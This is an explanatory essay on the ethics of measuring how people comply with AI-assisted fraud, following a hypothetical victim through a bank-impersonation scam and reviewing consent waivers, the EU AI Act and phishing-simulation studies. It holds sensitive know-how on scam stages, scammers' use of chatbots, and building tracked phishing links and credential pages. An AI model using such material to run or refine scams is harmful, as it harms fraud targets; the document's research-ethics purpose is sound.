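# Ethical Limits on Measuring How People Comply with AI-Driven Fraud

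## What fraud compliance is and how it can be measured

Fraud compliance is doing what a fraudster asks, such as sending money, giving up a password or installing software. The term refers only to the act, whatever the person's reason for it. *Introduction*, Dove's short chapter on the anatomy of scams, lists persuasion techniques, personal circumstances and the target's own beliefs among the possible reasons. Criminologists use the term "scam compliance" in much the same sense, as in *The application of scam compliance models to investment fraud offending* (2020), which draws on interviews with victims.

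People in the United States reported losing about $16 billion to fraud in 2025, about a quarter more than in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission. The FBI's internet crime report for the same year included a section on artificial intelligence for the first time. It listed 22,364 complaints of AI-related fraud and nearly $893 million in losses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. Both agencies add up what victims chose to report. Neither total includes a count of the people whom the same scammers approached without success, so researchers can't use these totals to calculate the rate they want, which is the share of people reached by an AI-run scam who follow its instructions.

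### From message to loss

To measure a compliance rate, researchers must define which act counts as compliance, because a scam has several stages. The target receives a message, clicks or replies, comes to trust the sender, and then submits credentials (a username and password) or agrees to pay. If the payment goes through, the victim may or may not recover the money.

Descriptions of the scammer's side tend to be shorter. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) divides it into ping, zing and sting, meaning making contact, stirring up emotion, and taking money or information. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) uses hook, line and sinker for romance-baiting, a fraud in which weeks of affectionate chat lead up to a fake investment. Both descriptions put everything to do with money into the last stage. That is too coarse for measurement, because agreeing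 to pay, paying and ending up poorer are different events, and a researcher who can observe one often cannot observe the next.

Suppose a bookkeeper named Carol Benning gets a text that seems to come from her bank. It warns of a $1,900 purchase on her card and asks her to reply if she does not recognise it. This pattern is common, and the FTC lists fake security alerts, followed by advice to move money to "protect" it, among the starting points of the costliest impersonation scams. At this point a researcher could record little more than that the message was sent and delivered, and perhaps that she opened it. This record matters because it supplies the denominator for a compliance rate. Researchers know how many messages they sent in a study, but in a real fraud the scammer has that number, and sometimes the company that carried the messages does too.

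Carol's reply is the easiest step in the sequence to measure, because a server logs replies and clicks to the second and nobody has to ask her anything. But a reply does not always lead to a loss. In *Exposed to Scams*, DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. They found that 47% had not engaged with the fraudster, 30% had engaged without losing money and 23% had lost money. The drop from engagement to loss varied widely by type of scam. Of the people who reported phishing, in which the fraudster imitates a trusted organisation, 18% engaged and 4% lost money. Job scams and online-purchase scams had similar engagement rates, 81% and 84%, but 25% of people who reported job scams lost money, compared with 47% for online-purchase scams. These rates do not describe the general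 public, because everyone in the sample had recognised a scam, at the time or later, and reported it. The researchers also suspect that people with larger losses were more willing to answer the survey.

Over the next two days "Daniel from the fraud team" exchanges about forty messages with Carol. He apologises for the trouble and tells her not to mention the case to staff at her branch, who may be under investigation. A researcher could keep the transcript, count the messages, time the gaps between them and ask Carol how much she trusts Daniel. *PreScam* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how a scam will develop, organises such material by dividing each victim's report into the first contact and a series of rounds. For each round it records what the scammer did, the psychological technique used and how the victim responded. Researchers can also use questionnaires. In the survey by DeLiema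 and colleagues, people who had lost money agreed more strongly that the fraudster had seemed official and that they had felt short of time than people who had engaged without losing any. They answered afterwards, though, and someone who has lost money has some reason to remember the fraudster as convincing.

On the third day Daniel sends a link to a copy of the bank's sign-in page. Carol types her username and password and presses the button. A researcher running such a page could log the button press and discard the password. Daniel then tells her that her account is no longer safe and asks her to move $8,400 to a new one. She replies that she will, and a researcher could record that promise too, as a line in the chat.

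The password and the promise give the scammer two ways to get the money. He can use the password to make the payment himself, without further action from Carol. If Carol makes the transfer, she has authorised it, and the payments industry calls this an authorised push payment scam. The classification scheme in the Federal Reserve's *Classify Whether an Incident is a Scam* covers both routes, as well as attempts, under one broad definition: "the use of deception or manipulation intended to achieve financial gain". *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) attributes much of the recent growth in online fraud losses to payments that victims start themselves.

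After agreeing to pay, Carol still has to open her banking app, get past its warning and press send, and she may ring her sister first. Among the people in the survey by DeLiema and colleagues who engaged with a scammer, 20% reported that a bank, shop or other organisation stepped in or tried to, generally when they were about to send money. Of those, 51% avoided a loss, compared with about 57% (30 out of every 53) of everyone who engaged. The 51% could still be a good result if clerks and cashiers mostly meet people whom the scammer has already convinced, but the survey has no comparison group that would settle this. The bank's ledger will show whether the $8,400 left Carol's account, but a researcher outside the bank learns of it only if the bank, the police or Carol shares the record.

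Carol's money lands in the account of a mule, a person who passes on stolen funds for criminals, often without knowing it. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* notes that fast payment systems and rapid laundering then limit how much anyone can recover. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) covers 3,900 incidents in which the bureau's recovery team asked banks to freeze a transfer. Banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion in attempted thefts, or 58%. That figure describes only incidents that reached the team, so it does not give the odds for an ordinary victim. In one incident, home buyers complied fully, wiring more than $449,000 after an email from someone posing as their attorneys, but the receiving bank still held the full amount when the request came. Carol calls her bank the next morning, after the mule has emptied the account. To record this last step, a researcher would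 have to follow her case for weeks or months to see how much money came back.

Real scams do not always run through the steps once and in order. In romance-baiting, as Gressel and colleagues describe it, the victim pays a little, sees a fake profit, often makes a real withdrawal and then pays again, so there are many payments and no obvious one to count. Scammers also look for people with money who seem lonely and trusting, and drop the rest early, so the people who reach the late steps are the ones the scammer decided to keep. Some scams are designed for wide exposure, others for a high conversion rate or a few very large sums, according to *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026). A compliance rate therefore tells a reader very little unless it is reported with both the type of scam and the step it measures.

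### What AI changes for measurement

In an older style of fraud, thousands of people receive the same email. The share who click describes how effective that email is, and a researcher can repeat the test by sending it again. A large language model, the kind of AI system that generates text in ChatGPT, can write a separate message for each person using whatever the scammer knows about them. A study of these messages measures the combined effect of the model, the operator's instructions and the information about each target, so the rate may change if any of these changes.

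Scammers also use AI to adapt the conversation to the target's replies. OpenAI found scammers pasting in messages that they appeared to have received from targets and asking ChatGPT to reply as the fake persona. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders of scam operations about AI from late 2024 onwards, and all of them reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Routine uses included drafting replies from the chat history. These conversations can last for weeks. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes an AI system that poses as a victim to study scammers, and follows one of its conversations for 28 days. A stranger opened with a compliment on Truth Social, and the two moved to another platform within the first five days. The scammer eventually pressed the supposed victim to install something, which the system never did.

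Scoring that encounter by its first reply would record a "yes" on day 0 and omit everything the scammer was working towards. A refusal is not final either, since the persona can apologise, wait a day and try another reason. It is more informative to record whether the target complied at any point within a stated period, how long it took and how many requests came before.

The harm a scam operation does depends on how many people it reaches and what each attempt costs, as well as on the rate at which targets comply, but a laboratory study normally measures only the rate. If a human scammer keeps up 20 conversations and 5% of the targets pay, there is one victim. An automated system that holds 2,000 conversations and persuades only 1% has 20 victims. Cheap conversation could also change who reaches the late steps of a scam. Scammers screen their targets because weeks of chat take labour, and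 if that labour costs almost nothing, they have less reason to drop anyone.

It is less clear how much of this has already happened. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that the scam operations it had banned that year used AI mainly to do familiar work faster, especially translating and writing messages. The insiders who spoke to Gressel and colleagues described trials in which one worker used AI to answer several victims at once, but none described a scam that AI ran from end to end. They said trafficked labour was still cheaper and senior staff kept the final step of extracting money for themselves. For now, studies in which an AI system conducts the whole approach partly examine what scammers could do next.

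### The vocabulary of studies on people

Researchers who want to watch a volunteer go through Carol's three days need approval from an ethics board, the committee that reviews research on people, known in the United States as an institutional review board. The board will normally expect informed consent, which means that volunteers agree to take part after the researchers explain what the study involves. Deception means that the researchers hide or misstate part of the purpose, for instance by telling volunteers that the study is about how people form relationships online. Debriefing means that the researchers explain afterwards what they did and why.

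Ecological validity is how closely the study situation resembles the real one. A volunteer who expects a trick, or who has nothing of her own at stake, is not in Carol's position. A proxy outcome is an act that researchers measure in place of the one they want to study but cannot measure. For example, Gressel and colleagues had a chat partner ask volunteers to install a harmless app, whereas a real scammer would have pushed a fraudulent investment platform.

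### Who wants the number

AI developers want to measure compliance so that they can judge their own models. In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the "critical capability levels" in its safety framework, which are the thresholds of dangerous ability it tests for. In March 2026 the company published new findings, which King (2026) introduced in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* as research into how AI could alter thought and behaviour "in negative and deceptive ways". The underlying study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), involved 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India and covered finance, health and public policy. Finance is the closest of these to fraud, but the study was about manipulation in general and did not stage a scam.

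Regulators have a legal reason to care about the end of the sequence. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative practices only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, so evidence that a model can change minds does not by itself show a breach. In April 2026, US Senator Maggie Hassan asked four voice-cloning firms, among other things, how many users they had flagged for breaking their rules on scams, according to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026). The answers would give the number of suspected scammers but not the number of victims. Banks have to decide when to delay or query a payment, and for that they would need to know how many of the customers who agree to pay will go on to send the money.

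Developers see even less of the late steps than banks do. When OpenAI shut down the accounts of a Cambodian operation in 2026, it could read the scammers' side of the work, and it estimated from this that they may have dealt with hundreds of targets. The total loss remained unknown, and OpenAI could not verify the individual losses, in the thousands of dollars, that users mentioned in their chats (OpenAI, *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation*, 2026).

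Researchers would normally fill such a gap with an experiment, but they cannot do so here. Akbulut and colleagues hold that causing people real harm in an experiment is not defensible, and they measure changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for harm. A research team could, with approval, send Carol the text message, let "Daniel" talk to her for two days and log when she pressed the button on a false sign-in page, but it could not take the $8,400 and wait to see whether she got it back.

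## Why an ethical study cannot include a real theft

To study Carol's case through to the theft, a research team would have to take her $8,400. The study would fail with or without her prior permission, though for different reasons.

### The consent dilemma

Suppose the team asks Carol to consent to the theft. A researcher tells her that a man calling himself Daniel will pose as her bank and try to make her move $8,400, and that the team will keep the money if she does. Carol signs the form. If she later sends the money, she does so under an agreement, so nobody has stolen it. Her behaviour has probably changed too, because fraud depends on the victim's false belief about who is asking and why, and Carol now knows both. She may refuse because she knows Daniel isn't from her bank, or pay because she thinks the study needs her to. Either way, the team learns little about what she would do if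 a real scammer texted her.

Now suppose the team does not ask for Carol's consent. She believes Daniel, so she behaves as the researchers need her to, but she loses real money and never agreed to it. In the United States, an ethics board can normally waive consent only if a study involves no more than minimal risk, which means risk no greater than that of daily life or routine examinations. Losing $8,400 is well beyond that, so the board could not normally approve the study without her consent.

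Researchers could also tell Carol part of the truth, for example that the study involves some deception. But she has not agreed to the loss unless they mention it, and if they do, she knows that someone will try to get money from her and can watch for the request.

The objection to taking people's money without asking is much older than online fraud. In 1979, a US national commission published the Belmont Report, which set out three principles for research on people: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. In *Research Involving Deception*, Oregon State University's guidance for its researchers, respect for persons means that people enter research voluntarily and with adequate information. Beneficence means protecting them from harm and weighing the risks against the benefits, and justice means sharing the burdens of research fairly. An unannounced theft would breach both respect for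 persons and beneficence. A realistic one would also be hard to reconcile with justice, because researchers would have to pick out people who seem lonely and trusting, as romance scammers do.

### The US conditions for waiving consent

The US regulation on research with human subjects, usually called the Common Rule, covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. Under section 46.116(f), a review board can waive consent only if it finds and documents that the study meets five conditions, according to the June 2026 text of *Protection of Human Subjects* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Oregon State University's guidance lists only four, omitting the condition on identifiable information.

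The table applies the conditions to two studies in which the team does not ask for consent. In the staged theft, "Daniel" takes Carol's $8,400 and the team keeps it. In the harmless simulation, the team emails her a false bank alert, logs whether she presses the button on a copy of the sign-in page, and discards the password.

| Condition for a waiver | Staged theft | Harmless simulation |
|---|---|---|
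| The research involves no more than minimal risk | Fails, because the design includes a large loss for everyone who complies | Can pass, if the page stores no password and the team keeps the results confidential |
| The research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver | Passes, because a warned victim behaves differently | Passes for the same reason, unless a study with consent could answer the question |
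| If the research uses identifiable information, it could not practicably use anonymous information | Probably passes, because the team must know whose money it has | Passes if the team has to link clicks to people; does not apply if it records only totals |
| The waiver will not adversely affect people's rights and welfare | Fails, because the team takes their property | Open to argument |
| People receive further information afterwards, whenever appropriate | Can pass, though an explanation does not return the money | Passes with a debriefing |

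If a study fails a condition for a waiver, the value of its findings cannot make up for that. When a board decides whether to approve research, it weighs the risks to participants against the importance of the knowledge, so a risky study with informed volunteers can go ahead if the question matters enough. The waiver conditions do not include this tradeoff. A team could cite the $16 billion Americans reported losing to fraud in 2025 as a good reason to fund its study, but the figure would not help the study qualify for a waiver.

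A staged theft carries more than minimal risk, even though fraud is part of daily life, because the definition of minimal risk compares both the probability and the magnitude of harm. Most people receive scam messages, but few lose $8,400 in any given month. The study would make that loss the planned result for everyone who complied. If 5% of 1,000 participants did so, the team would have taken $420,000 from 50 people. The harmless simulation is much closer to everyday risk, since it adds one false message to an inbox that already receives them and takes no money from anyone who complies. The board still has to consider the risk of embarrassment, because the definition covers discomfort as well as harm.

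The practicability condition is easier to meet than it looks. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) advises its researchers that the question is whether they could practicably do the research without the waiver. Researchers who are able to ask people for consent can still meet this condition if asking would ruin the scientific validity of the results. Warned victims behave differently, which spoils a theft with consent and so counts in favour of a waiver, but it can't make up for the victim's loss.

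For a harmless simulation, most of the disagreement is about rights and welfare. Emory University's *Waiver of Consent* directs boards to consider whether participants would generally object if they knew about the waiver and its purpose. Complaints after earlier live simulations suggest that some would. *Designing and Conducting Phishing Experiments*, as quoted in the blog post *ethical phishing experiments have to lie?* from the internet research group CAIDA, argues that the right to know the truth "is not a recognized absolute right", and that a waiver therefore need not violate anyone's rights. The paper is by Peter Finn, a psychologist who had reviewed such experiments for an ethics board, and Markus Jakobsson, who had designed and run them. Even if their argument justifies a false email, it does not justify taking Carol's money, because her right to the money does not depend on a right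 to the truth.

The legal bar has some gaps. A separate waiver, in section 46.116(e), has no minimal-risk condition, but it covers only studies of public benefit or service programmes that state or local officials run or approve, so it would not cover an imitation bank scam. The Common Rule also does not bind a company that funds its own research outside federal regulation. In other countries an ethics committee may only advise, as at the University of Zurich before the 2025 Reddit persuasion experiment. A team outside the Common Rule would still be taking money from someone who had not agreed to lose it, so the ethical objection applies whoever funds the research.

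### Deception that participants accept beforehand

Federal regulators allow some deceptive studies to proceed without full board review. The exemption, in section 46.104(d)(3), is for "benign behavioral interventions" with adults. Such an intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive. It must be unlikely to have a significant lasting effect, and the researcher must have no reason to think that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. The regulation's examples are playing an online game, solving puzzles under various noise conditions, and dividing a nominal amount of cash received in the study.

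Participants must agree to the intervention beforehand. If the researchers plan to deceive them, participants must also agree to take part after being told that they will be unaware of, or misled about, the nature or purposes of the research. This is called authorised deception. It excludes the staged theft, which is not harmless, and the false bank alert, because Carol has not agreed to anything when the email arrives.

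In *Attachment B* (HHS, 2017), an advisory committee to the US Department of Health and Human Services interpreted "brief" as a few minutes to a few hours, all on one day. That excludes anything like the weeks of chat in romance-baiting. One of the committee's test cases resembles a staged scam. College students use an imitation dating app, and a member of the study team poses as a prospective date and rejects each of them. The students know in advance that the researchers are withholding some of the goals and methods. The committee concluded that the study does not qualify, because many students would feel ashamed, embarrassed and humiliated, both by the rejection and by the explanation afterwards. People who discover that they trusted a fake banker might well feel the same.

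A study that does not qualify for the exemption goes to a review board, which can still approve it with ordinary consent or with a consent form that leaves out some details. Those omissions must meet the same five conditions as a full waiver.

The American Psychological Association's standards, which Oregon State University reproduces, allow psychologists to use deception only if the study's value justifies it and no effective alternative without deception is feasible. Psychologists may not deceive people about research that they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception no later than the end of data collection and let participants withdraw their data. Oregon State University also considers deception generally unacceptable if people might have declined to take part had they known the true purpose. Few people would join a study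 knowing it would take $8,400 from them, so a real theft would fail this test. A harmless simulation might fail it too, depending on how strictly the board interprets "might".

### Whether the EU's AI Act reaches these studies

The European Union's AI Act requires consent for some tests of AI systems outside the laboratory, but this requirement probably does not apply to most studies of fraud compliance. *Recital 141*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes special arrangements under which companies can test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before selling them. The companies must obtain informed consent from the people involved, except in some law enforcement testing. An annex to the Act lists the high-risk systems covered, which include those used in hiring, education and credit scoring. A chatbot that imitates a scammer to see how people respond does not obviously fit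 that list, and a university team studying victims is not usually preparing a product for sale.

The Act may still apply to such a study. Article 2, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's database of AI laws, has two exclusions for research. One covers systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A purpose-built scam agent might qualify, but a commercial chatbot with new instructions is a harder case. The other covers research and testing before a system reaches the market, but expressly leaves out testing in real-world conditions. Where neither exclusion applies, Article 5's ban on seriously harmful manipulation could be relevant to a study that took real money. A newer provision, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 60a AI Act*, lets member states permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in certain regulated products, but it too is for providers, so it adds nothing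 for studies of fraud victims. For European researchers who want to send someone a false bank alert, the constraints on consent will probably come mainly from their ethics committee and from data protection law, which still applies alongside the Act.

### Resnik and Finn's case for live phishing experiments

In 2017 the bioethicist David Resnik and Peter Finn, the psychologist who had worked with Jakobsson, argued that researchers can ethically send imitation phishing emails to people who have not agreed to receive them. They conceded that such experiments involve deception and breach widely accepted requirements for informed consent. They thought researchers could justify this by minimising the risks, protecting privacy and confidentiality, letting people opt out before the study starts, and debriefing them afterwards. They also held that organisations not bound by the Common Rule should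 follow its principles voluntarily.

With opt-out enrolment, an organisation announces that a study may take place and includes everyone who does not decline. Resnik and Finn preferred this to opt-in enrolment, in which people volunteer, because they worried that volunteers would be unusually wary of phishing. In an invented example, a company has 1,000 employees. Half are cautious and click on 5% of phishing emails, and half are trusting and click on 25%, so the true click rate is 15%. If 60% of the cautious employees and 20% of the trusting ones volunteer, the study has 300 cautious participants and 100 trusting ones, and the measured rate is 10%. If everyone is included by default, and 10% of the cautious employees and 2% of the trusting ones opt out, the measured rate is about 15.4%.

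It is hard to find out whether real volunteers differ this much. Resnik and Finn suggested comparing the two methods directly, but noted that researchers who have not asked people for consent will usually lack the information they need, such as how much those people already know about online security. Opt-out enrolment also has a weakness as a form of respect for persons, because an employee who never read the announcement is enrolled without having consented. The board therefore still has to grant a waiver.

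Resnik and Finn cited evidence on harm from Smith and Richardson's *Amelioration of deception and harm in psychological research* (1983), a survey of 464 undergraduates who had recently taken part in psychology experiments. Students who had been deceived rated their experience more positively than those who had not. Among students who felt harmed, effective debriefing seemed to eliminate the negative effects.

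This is modest support for sending strangers a false email, because the students had all agreed to take part in some kind of experiment and the survey relied on their own impressions of harm and of the debriefing. Rubin criticized the survey in 1985, and *On Deceiving Ourselves About Deception. Reply to Rubin* (1985) answered that he had misunderstood its purpose, which was to measure students' overall view of all their research experiences, not the effects of particular manipulations. That may well answer Rubin, but it also means that the survey can't show that debriefing would repair a particular injury, least of all the loss of savings.

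Debriefing people after a fake scam can also harm them, because it tells them they fell for something, which they may not have realised and may not want to know. Oregon State University calls this "inflicted insight" in its guidance and lets a review board drop the debriefing if it would do more damage than the deception did. Finn and Jakobsson had already questioned whether debriefing was appropriate in realistic phishing studies. Resnik and Finn supported it, and advised researchers to choose samples large enough to give a reliable answer but small enough to debrief in person.

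The argument that safeguards can plausibly make up for missing consent is persuasive for a harmless email because so little is at stake. The same safeguards do much less for someone who has lost money. Confidentiality keeps her name out of the results and debriefing tells her where the money went, but neither returns it. The obvious way to minimise the risk to her is not to take her money at all.

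### Refunds, open-ended consent and infection trials

The most tempting workaround is to take the money and return it immediately. If Carol sends $8,400 at 10:00 to an account the team controls, and the team returns it at 10:01, the researchers observe a real payment and she loses no money.

The study has still exposed Carol to risks she didn't agree to. A mortgage payment might bounce before the refund arrives, the refund might fail, or her bank might freeze the account. The team could reduce these risks by shortening the delay, and could remove them by stopping the payment before it left her account. Carol has finished complying when she presses send, so moving the money adds risk without adding information about compliance. The eCFR text requires procedures that do not expose people to risk unnecessarily.

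By delaying the refund, the researchers could see how long Carol took to notice the missing money, whether she called her bank and whether she told her sister. But they would have to leave her believing for hours or days that she had lost her savings, which is the kind of distress the psychologists' rules are meant to prevent.

Repayment does not supply the missing permission either. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* holds that debriefing cannot undo a deception, because people cannot consent to it retrospectively. A refund cannot undo a theft for the same reason. Carol might say afterwards that she didn't mind, and mean it, but the team did not know that when it took her money, and the next participant might mind a great deal.

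Another proposal is to ask people to consent to a loss without describing it. The form might read: "You may lose money during this study. We cannot tell you how, when or how much." US regulations leave little room for this. Researchers must describe reasonably foreseeable risks and, when appropriate, any additional costs of taking part. A board can let them omit these details only under the conditions for waiving consent, including minimal risk, so it could not allow the omission when the loss is large. Even when a board allows omissions, researchers must give people the information that a reasonable person would want before deciding, and most people would want to know the amount. The form also may not ask Carol to give up her legal rights, including any claim to get her money back.

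A better version of the idea would cap the loss. Carol might agree to lose up to $200 at some point in the next six months, through an approach that she will not recognise as part of the study. A board could at least consider this, since she knows the worst that can happen and has accepted it. This is probably as close to theft as consent allows, but it isn't theft, because she has permitted the loss. The study could also harm her, because she would spend six months knowing that a fake scam is coming. She may distrust genuine messages from her bank, or mistake a real scammer for one of the researchers and pay him, expecting a debriefing. People who would sign such a form may also handle money differently from everyone else, so the worry about who volunteers applies here too.

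Infection trials seem to set a more encouraging precedent for including a real theft in a study. Researchers in these trials deliberately infect healthy volunteers with a disease such as influenza or malaria, under medical supervision, to test a vaccine or treatment. It seems odd that a review board can approve this but cannot approve taking a participant's money.

The comparison is right about risk, since boards can approve studies well above minimal risk when volunteers understand the danger and accept it. But infection researchers can obtain full consent to the harm and still observe what they are studying, because the malaria parasite multiplies in a volunteer's blood regardless of what she knows about it. Daniel's request works only while Carol believes him, so telling her about the fraud to get her consent could stop it.

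Researchers can hide some things from volunteers who have consented. In a vaccine trial where volunteers agree to be infected, they may not know whether they received the vaccine or a placebo. A fraud study could similarly tell Carol that only half the participants will hear from a fake scammer. But not knowing which injection they received doesn't protect the vaccine volunteers from infection, whereas Carol's uncertainty puts her on guard against the scam. Some people who expect a scam will still fall for one, so how much this matters would have to be measured. A study with informed volunteers still has some value, but its result describes people who have been warned.

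Criminal law is a further obstacle, though the details vary by country. An ethics board cannot authorize a crime, and the Common Rule leaves in place state and local laws that give participants more protection. Refunding the money would not reliably protect researchers from criminal liability. In England and Wales, theft requires an intention to deprive the owner permanently, so a plan to return the money might defeat that charge. Fraud under the Fraud Act 2006 does not require a permanent loss, although prosecutors would still have to prove dishonesty.

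### Attempted and completed fraud

Researchers cannot stage a completed theft, but they can sometimes stage an attempt and stop it before it does harm. The false sign-in page that discards Carol's password is one example, and a false payment page that is not connected to a bank would be another.

Ethics boards do approve simulated fraud attempts. *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention* reports a hospital study in which researchers sent an imitation phishing email and compared the clicks of 819 people. The hospital, Norway's regional committees for medical and health research ethics and the Norwegian Center for Research Data all cleared the study. The researchers informed administrators beforehand and included a debriefing.

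However, a board won't necessarily approve a study just because nobody loses money. One false email takes a moment of Carol's time. Two days of messages from "Daniel", warning her that her savings are in danger and telling her not to talk to her branch, could frighten her badly even if the payment page at the end were a dummy. A board would find it much harder to call that minimal risk, so the team would probably need Carol to agree to take part in a study of some kind, without telling her that it included a scam. The stages of fraud where conversational AI might matter most are therefore among the hardest to study on people who haven't consented to any research.

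Even the most complete study ends when Carol presses send. The team can show her an imitation of her bank's warning and see whether she ignores it, but they can't measure how her real bank would respond or whether she would get any of the money back.

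## Phishing simulations sent to people who have not agreed to them

A phishing simulation is a harmless imitation of a fraudulent message, sent to see who responds. Most simulations are for staff training rather than research. According to *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), the US Department of Health and Human Services recommends that medium and large healthcare organisations run one every month, and selling simulations to employers is a multi-billion-dollar business. Researchers use the same tools because recipients who haven't volunteered and don't know which message is fake behave much as they would on any other working day. However, a simulation has to stop early in the scam, at a click or a submitted password.

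### From permission to debriefing

A research team that wants to send simulated phishing emails to a firm's staff first needs the firm's permission, because the firm runs the mailboxes and owns the accounts at risk. Several offices may have to agree. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested emails on staff at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. The study needed agreement from the data protection officers of two institutions, from the university's administration and security officer, and from its staff council, an elected body that represents employees. The council accepted that nobody could opt out.

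An employer in the European Union also needs a legal basis for handling staff data. The holding company in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) relied on its "legitimate interest" in security, which does not depend on consent, and told employees that simulated phishing was part of their training. Nobody asks Carol to agree in this process. If the study needs an ethics board's approval, the board has to waive the requirement for her consent under the conditions described earlier.

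The team then chooses a lure, which is the message's story. It might be an expiring password, a shared invoice or a change to the holiday rules. Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, based their three lures on attacks that had already worked at the university they studied.

A good mail filter would stop many simulated phishing messages, so the firm's security staff put the sender on an allowlist, a list of senders the filter lets through. In two separate months of the study by Ho and colleagues, someone set up the allowlist rules wrongly for one group of staff. The filter quarantined nearly all of that group's messages, and the researchers had to drop the group for that month.

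Allowlisting also turns the rate into the share of people who comply once a message has reached them, whereas filters block some of a real scammer's messages. How many they block depends on the message. At the university that Bethany and colleagues studied, about 5% of phishing attempts got past the filters over 60 days. But when Czybik and colleagues exposed 3,949 of their own emails to the commercial filter in Braunschweig, it flagged only one. Allowlisting may therefore inflate the rate very little for newly written messages from unfamiliar addresses.

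The timing of the emails matters because staff can warn each other. *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023) sent its emails a few at a time after the lunch break to make this less likely. Czybik and colleagues spread theirs over two weeks.

Each recipient gets a different link, which might end in a random string of 22 characters, the length that Czybik and colleagues used. When someone opens the link, the server looks up the string and records which message worked and when. The team can keep the list that connects strings to names, leave it with the employer, or make no list and count clicks by group. An invisible image in the email can also show that a recipient opened it, because the mail program has to fetch the image from the server, though many programs block such images.

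The link leads to a landing page. Ho and colleagues and Czybik and colleagues used a page that immediately told most people they had clicked on a simulation, so the click was the last step of the scam that either team could observe. Ho and colleagues also recorded how many seconds people spent on the training page and whether they pressed a button to confirm they had finished it. Bethany and colleagues used a false sign-in page and showed the warning only after someone had entered data. Their system could log whether a person received the message, opened it, clicked, replied, opened an attachment, entered data or reported the email to the security team. Carol's entry in such a log might show that she opened the message at 14:10, clicked at 14:11, submitted the form at 14:12 and did not report the email.

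Debriefing varies more than any other practice. In Braunschweig, staff received a briefing a week before the first email and another message a week after the last one. At UC San Diego Health, the medical centre in Ho and colleagues' study, employees knew that simulations took place, but the only explanation afterwards was a training page that some of them saw when they clicked.

### Recording a password without keeping it

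A click shows only that the recipient was curious or careless enough to open a page. Submitting credentials is closer to what a fraudster wants, and a team can record it safely in several ways.

The simplest option is to let the form work normally and discard what people enter. When Carol submits the form, her browser sends her username and password to the team's server, which records that a form arrived from her link and deletes both fields. The system that Bethany and colleagues used stored none of the data people entered. The password still crosses the network, so the team has to encrypt the connection and make sure that no error log or backup saves it.

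Stopping the password from leaving Carol's computer is safer. A short script on the page can catch the button press, empty both fields and send the server only the code from her link. Receiving the code shows that she submitted the form, and the server never has a password to leak.

Neither method shows whether the password was genuine. A suspicious employee may type nonsense to see what happens, and both methods would count her as a victim. If 100 people submit the form and 15 of them type nonsense, the team would record 100 victims, but a real attacker would have gained only 85 working passwords. The team can instead test each login on the genuine service, record whether it worked, and discard the password. This gives the most accurate count, but it requires the team to relay working passwords, and a mistake would do real damage.

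Some teams store nothing that people type into a copied login page and then forward them to the real website, as the researchers did with employees in *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company*. An employee who is forwarded this way will probably assume that she mistyped her password and sign in again. This helps protect the data, since she has no reason to warn her colleagues, but she won't learn what happened unless somebody tells her later.

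### The first experiments

Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz's *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments* (2006) describes a problem that later simulations have also had to solve. To be ethical, an experiment must not expose participants to any risk, but to be accurate, it must estimate the success rate of a real attack rather than just an upper or lower limit on it. These requirements conflict because a safeguard that participants can notice may change how they behave.

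Their solution used eBay's system for messages between users. The researchers sent eBay users what looked like a question from another user, presented in a way that a scammer could have imitated. The link led to eBay's own sign-in page, where recipients had to sign in before they could answer. The researchers could therefore tell from a reply that the person had followed the link and entered a password, which only eBay received.

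According to *More Internet users may be taking phishing bait than thought* (2006), as many as 14% of the people targeted responded to a single attack, compared with earlier estimates of about 3% a year. The gap is larger than it looks, because the yearly figure covers many attempts and should be the higher of the two. But the 14% comes from one well-designed lure on one site. The lure led to a genuine page, so a careful user who checked the address before signing in would have found nothing wrong.

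eBay had not commissioned the study. The researchers told the company about it afterwards, as Jakobsson explained to the technology news site ARN. A few months later criminals began using the same attack on a large scale, and the team was "terrified" that it had given them the idea, until it turned out that the attack had already existed on a smaller scale. Jakobsson said that eBay welcomed the results but did not experiment on its own customers, for reasons of public relations.

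The Indiana University experiment that Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues published as *Social Phishing* in 2007 caused much more trouble. The researchers identified students' friends from public social-network pages, then sent students an email with a link that seemed to come from a friend. A comparison group received the same kind of message from a stranger with a university address. The link led to a page that asked for the student's university login and checked it against the university's system. Of the 487 students whose email seemed to come from a friend, 349 (72%) entered a valid login, compared with 15 of the 94 (16%) whose email came from a stranger.

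The university's ethics board had approved the study without requiring prior consent, and the researchers debriefed the students by email and opened a website for comments. About 30 people complained, under 2% of those involved. Some called the study unethical or illegal and wanted the researchers punished, and many wrongly believed that the team had broken into their email accounts. The team had no need to, because anyone can forge the sender's name on an email. Part of the anger came from students who had done nothing themselves but whose names the researchers had used to deceive their friends.

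### The case against telling people

Finn and Jakobsson argued that a false email should not harm people if the team protects whatever data they hand over, but that debriefing might harm them. They therefore proposed that this possible harm could partly justify omitting debriefing from studies where people receive the false message in their daily lives.

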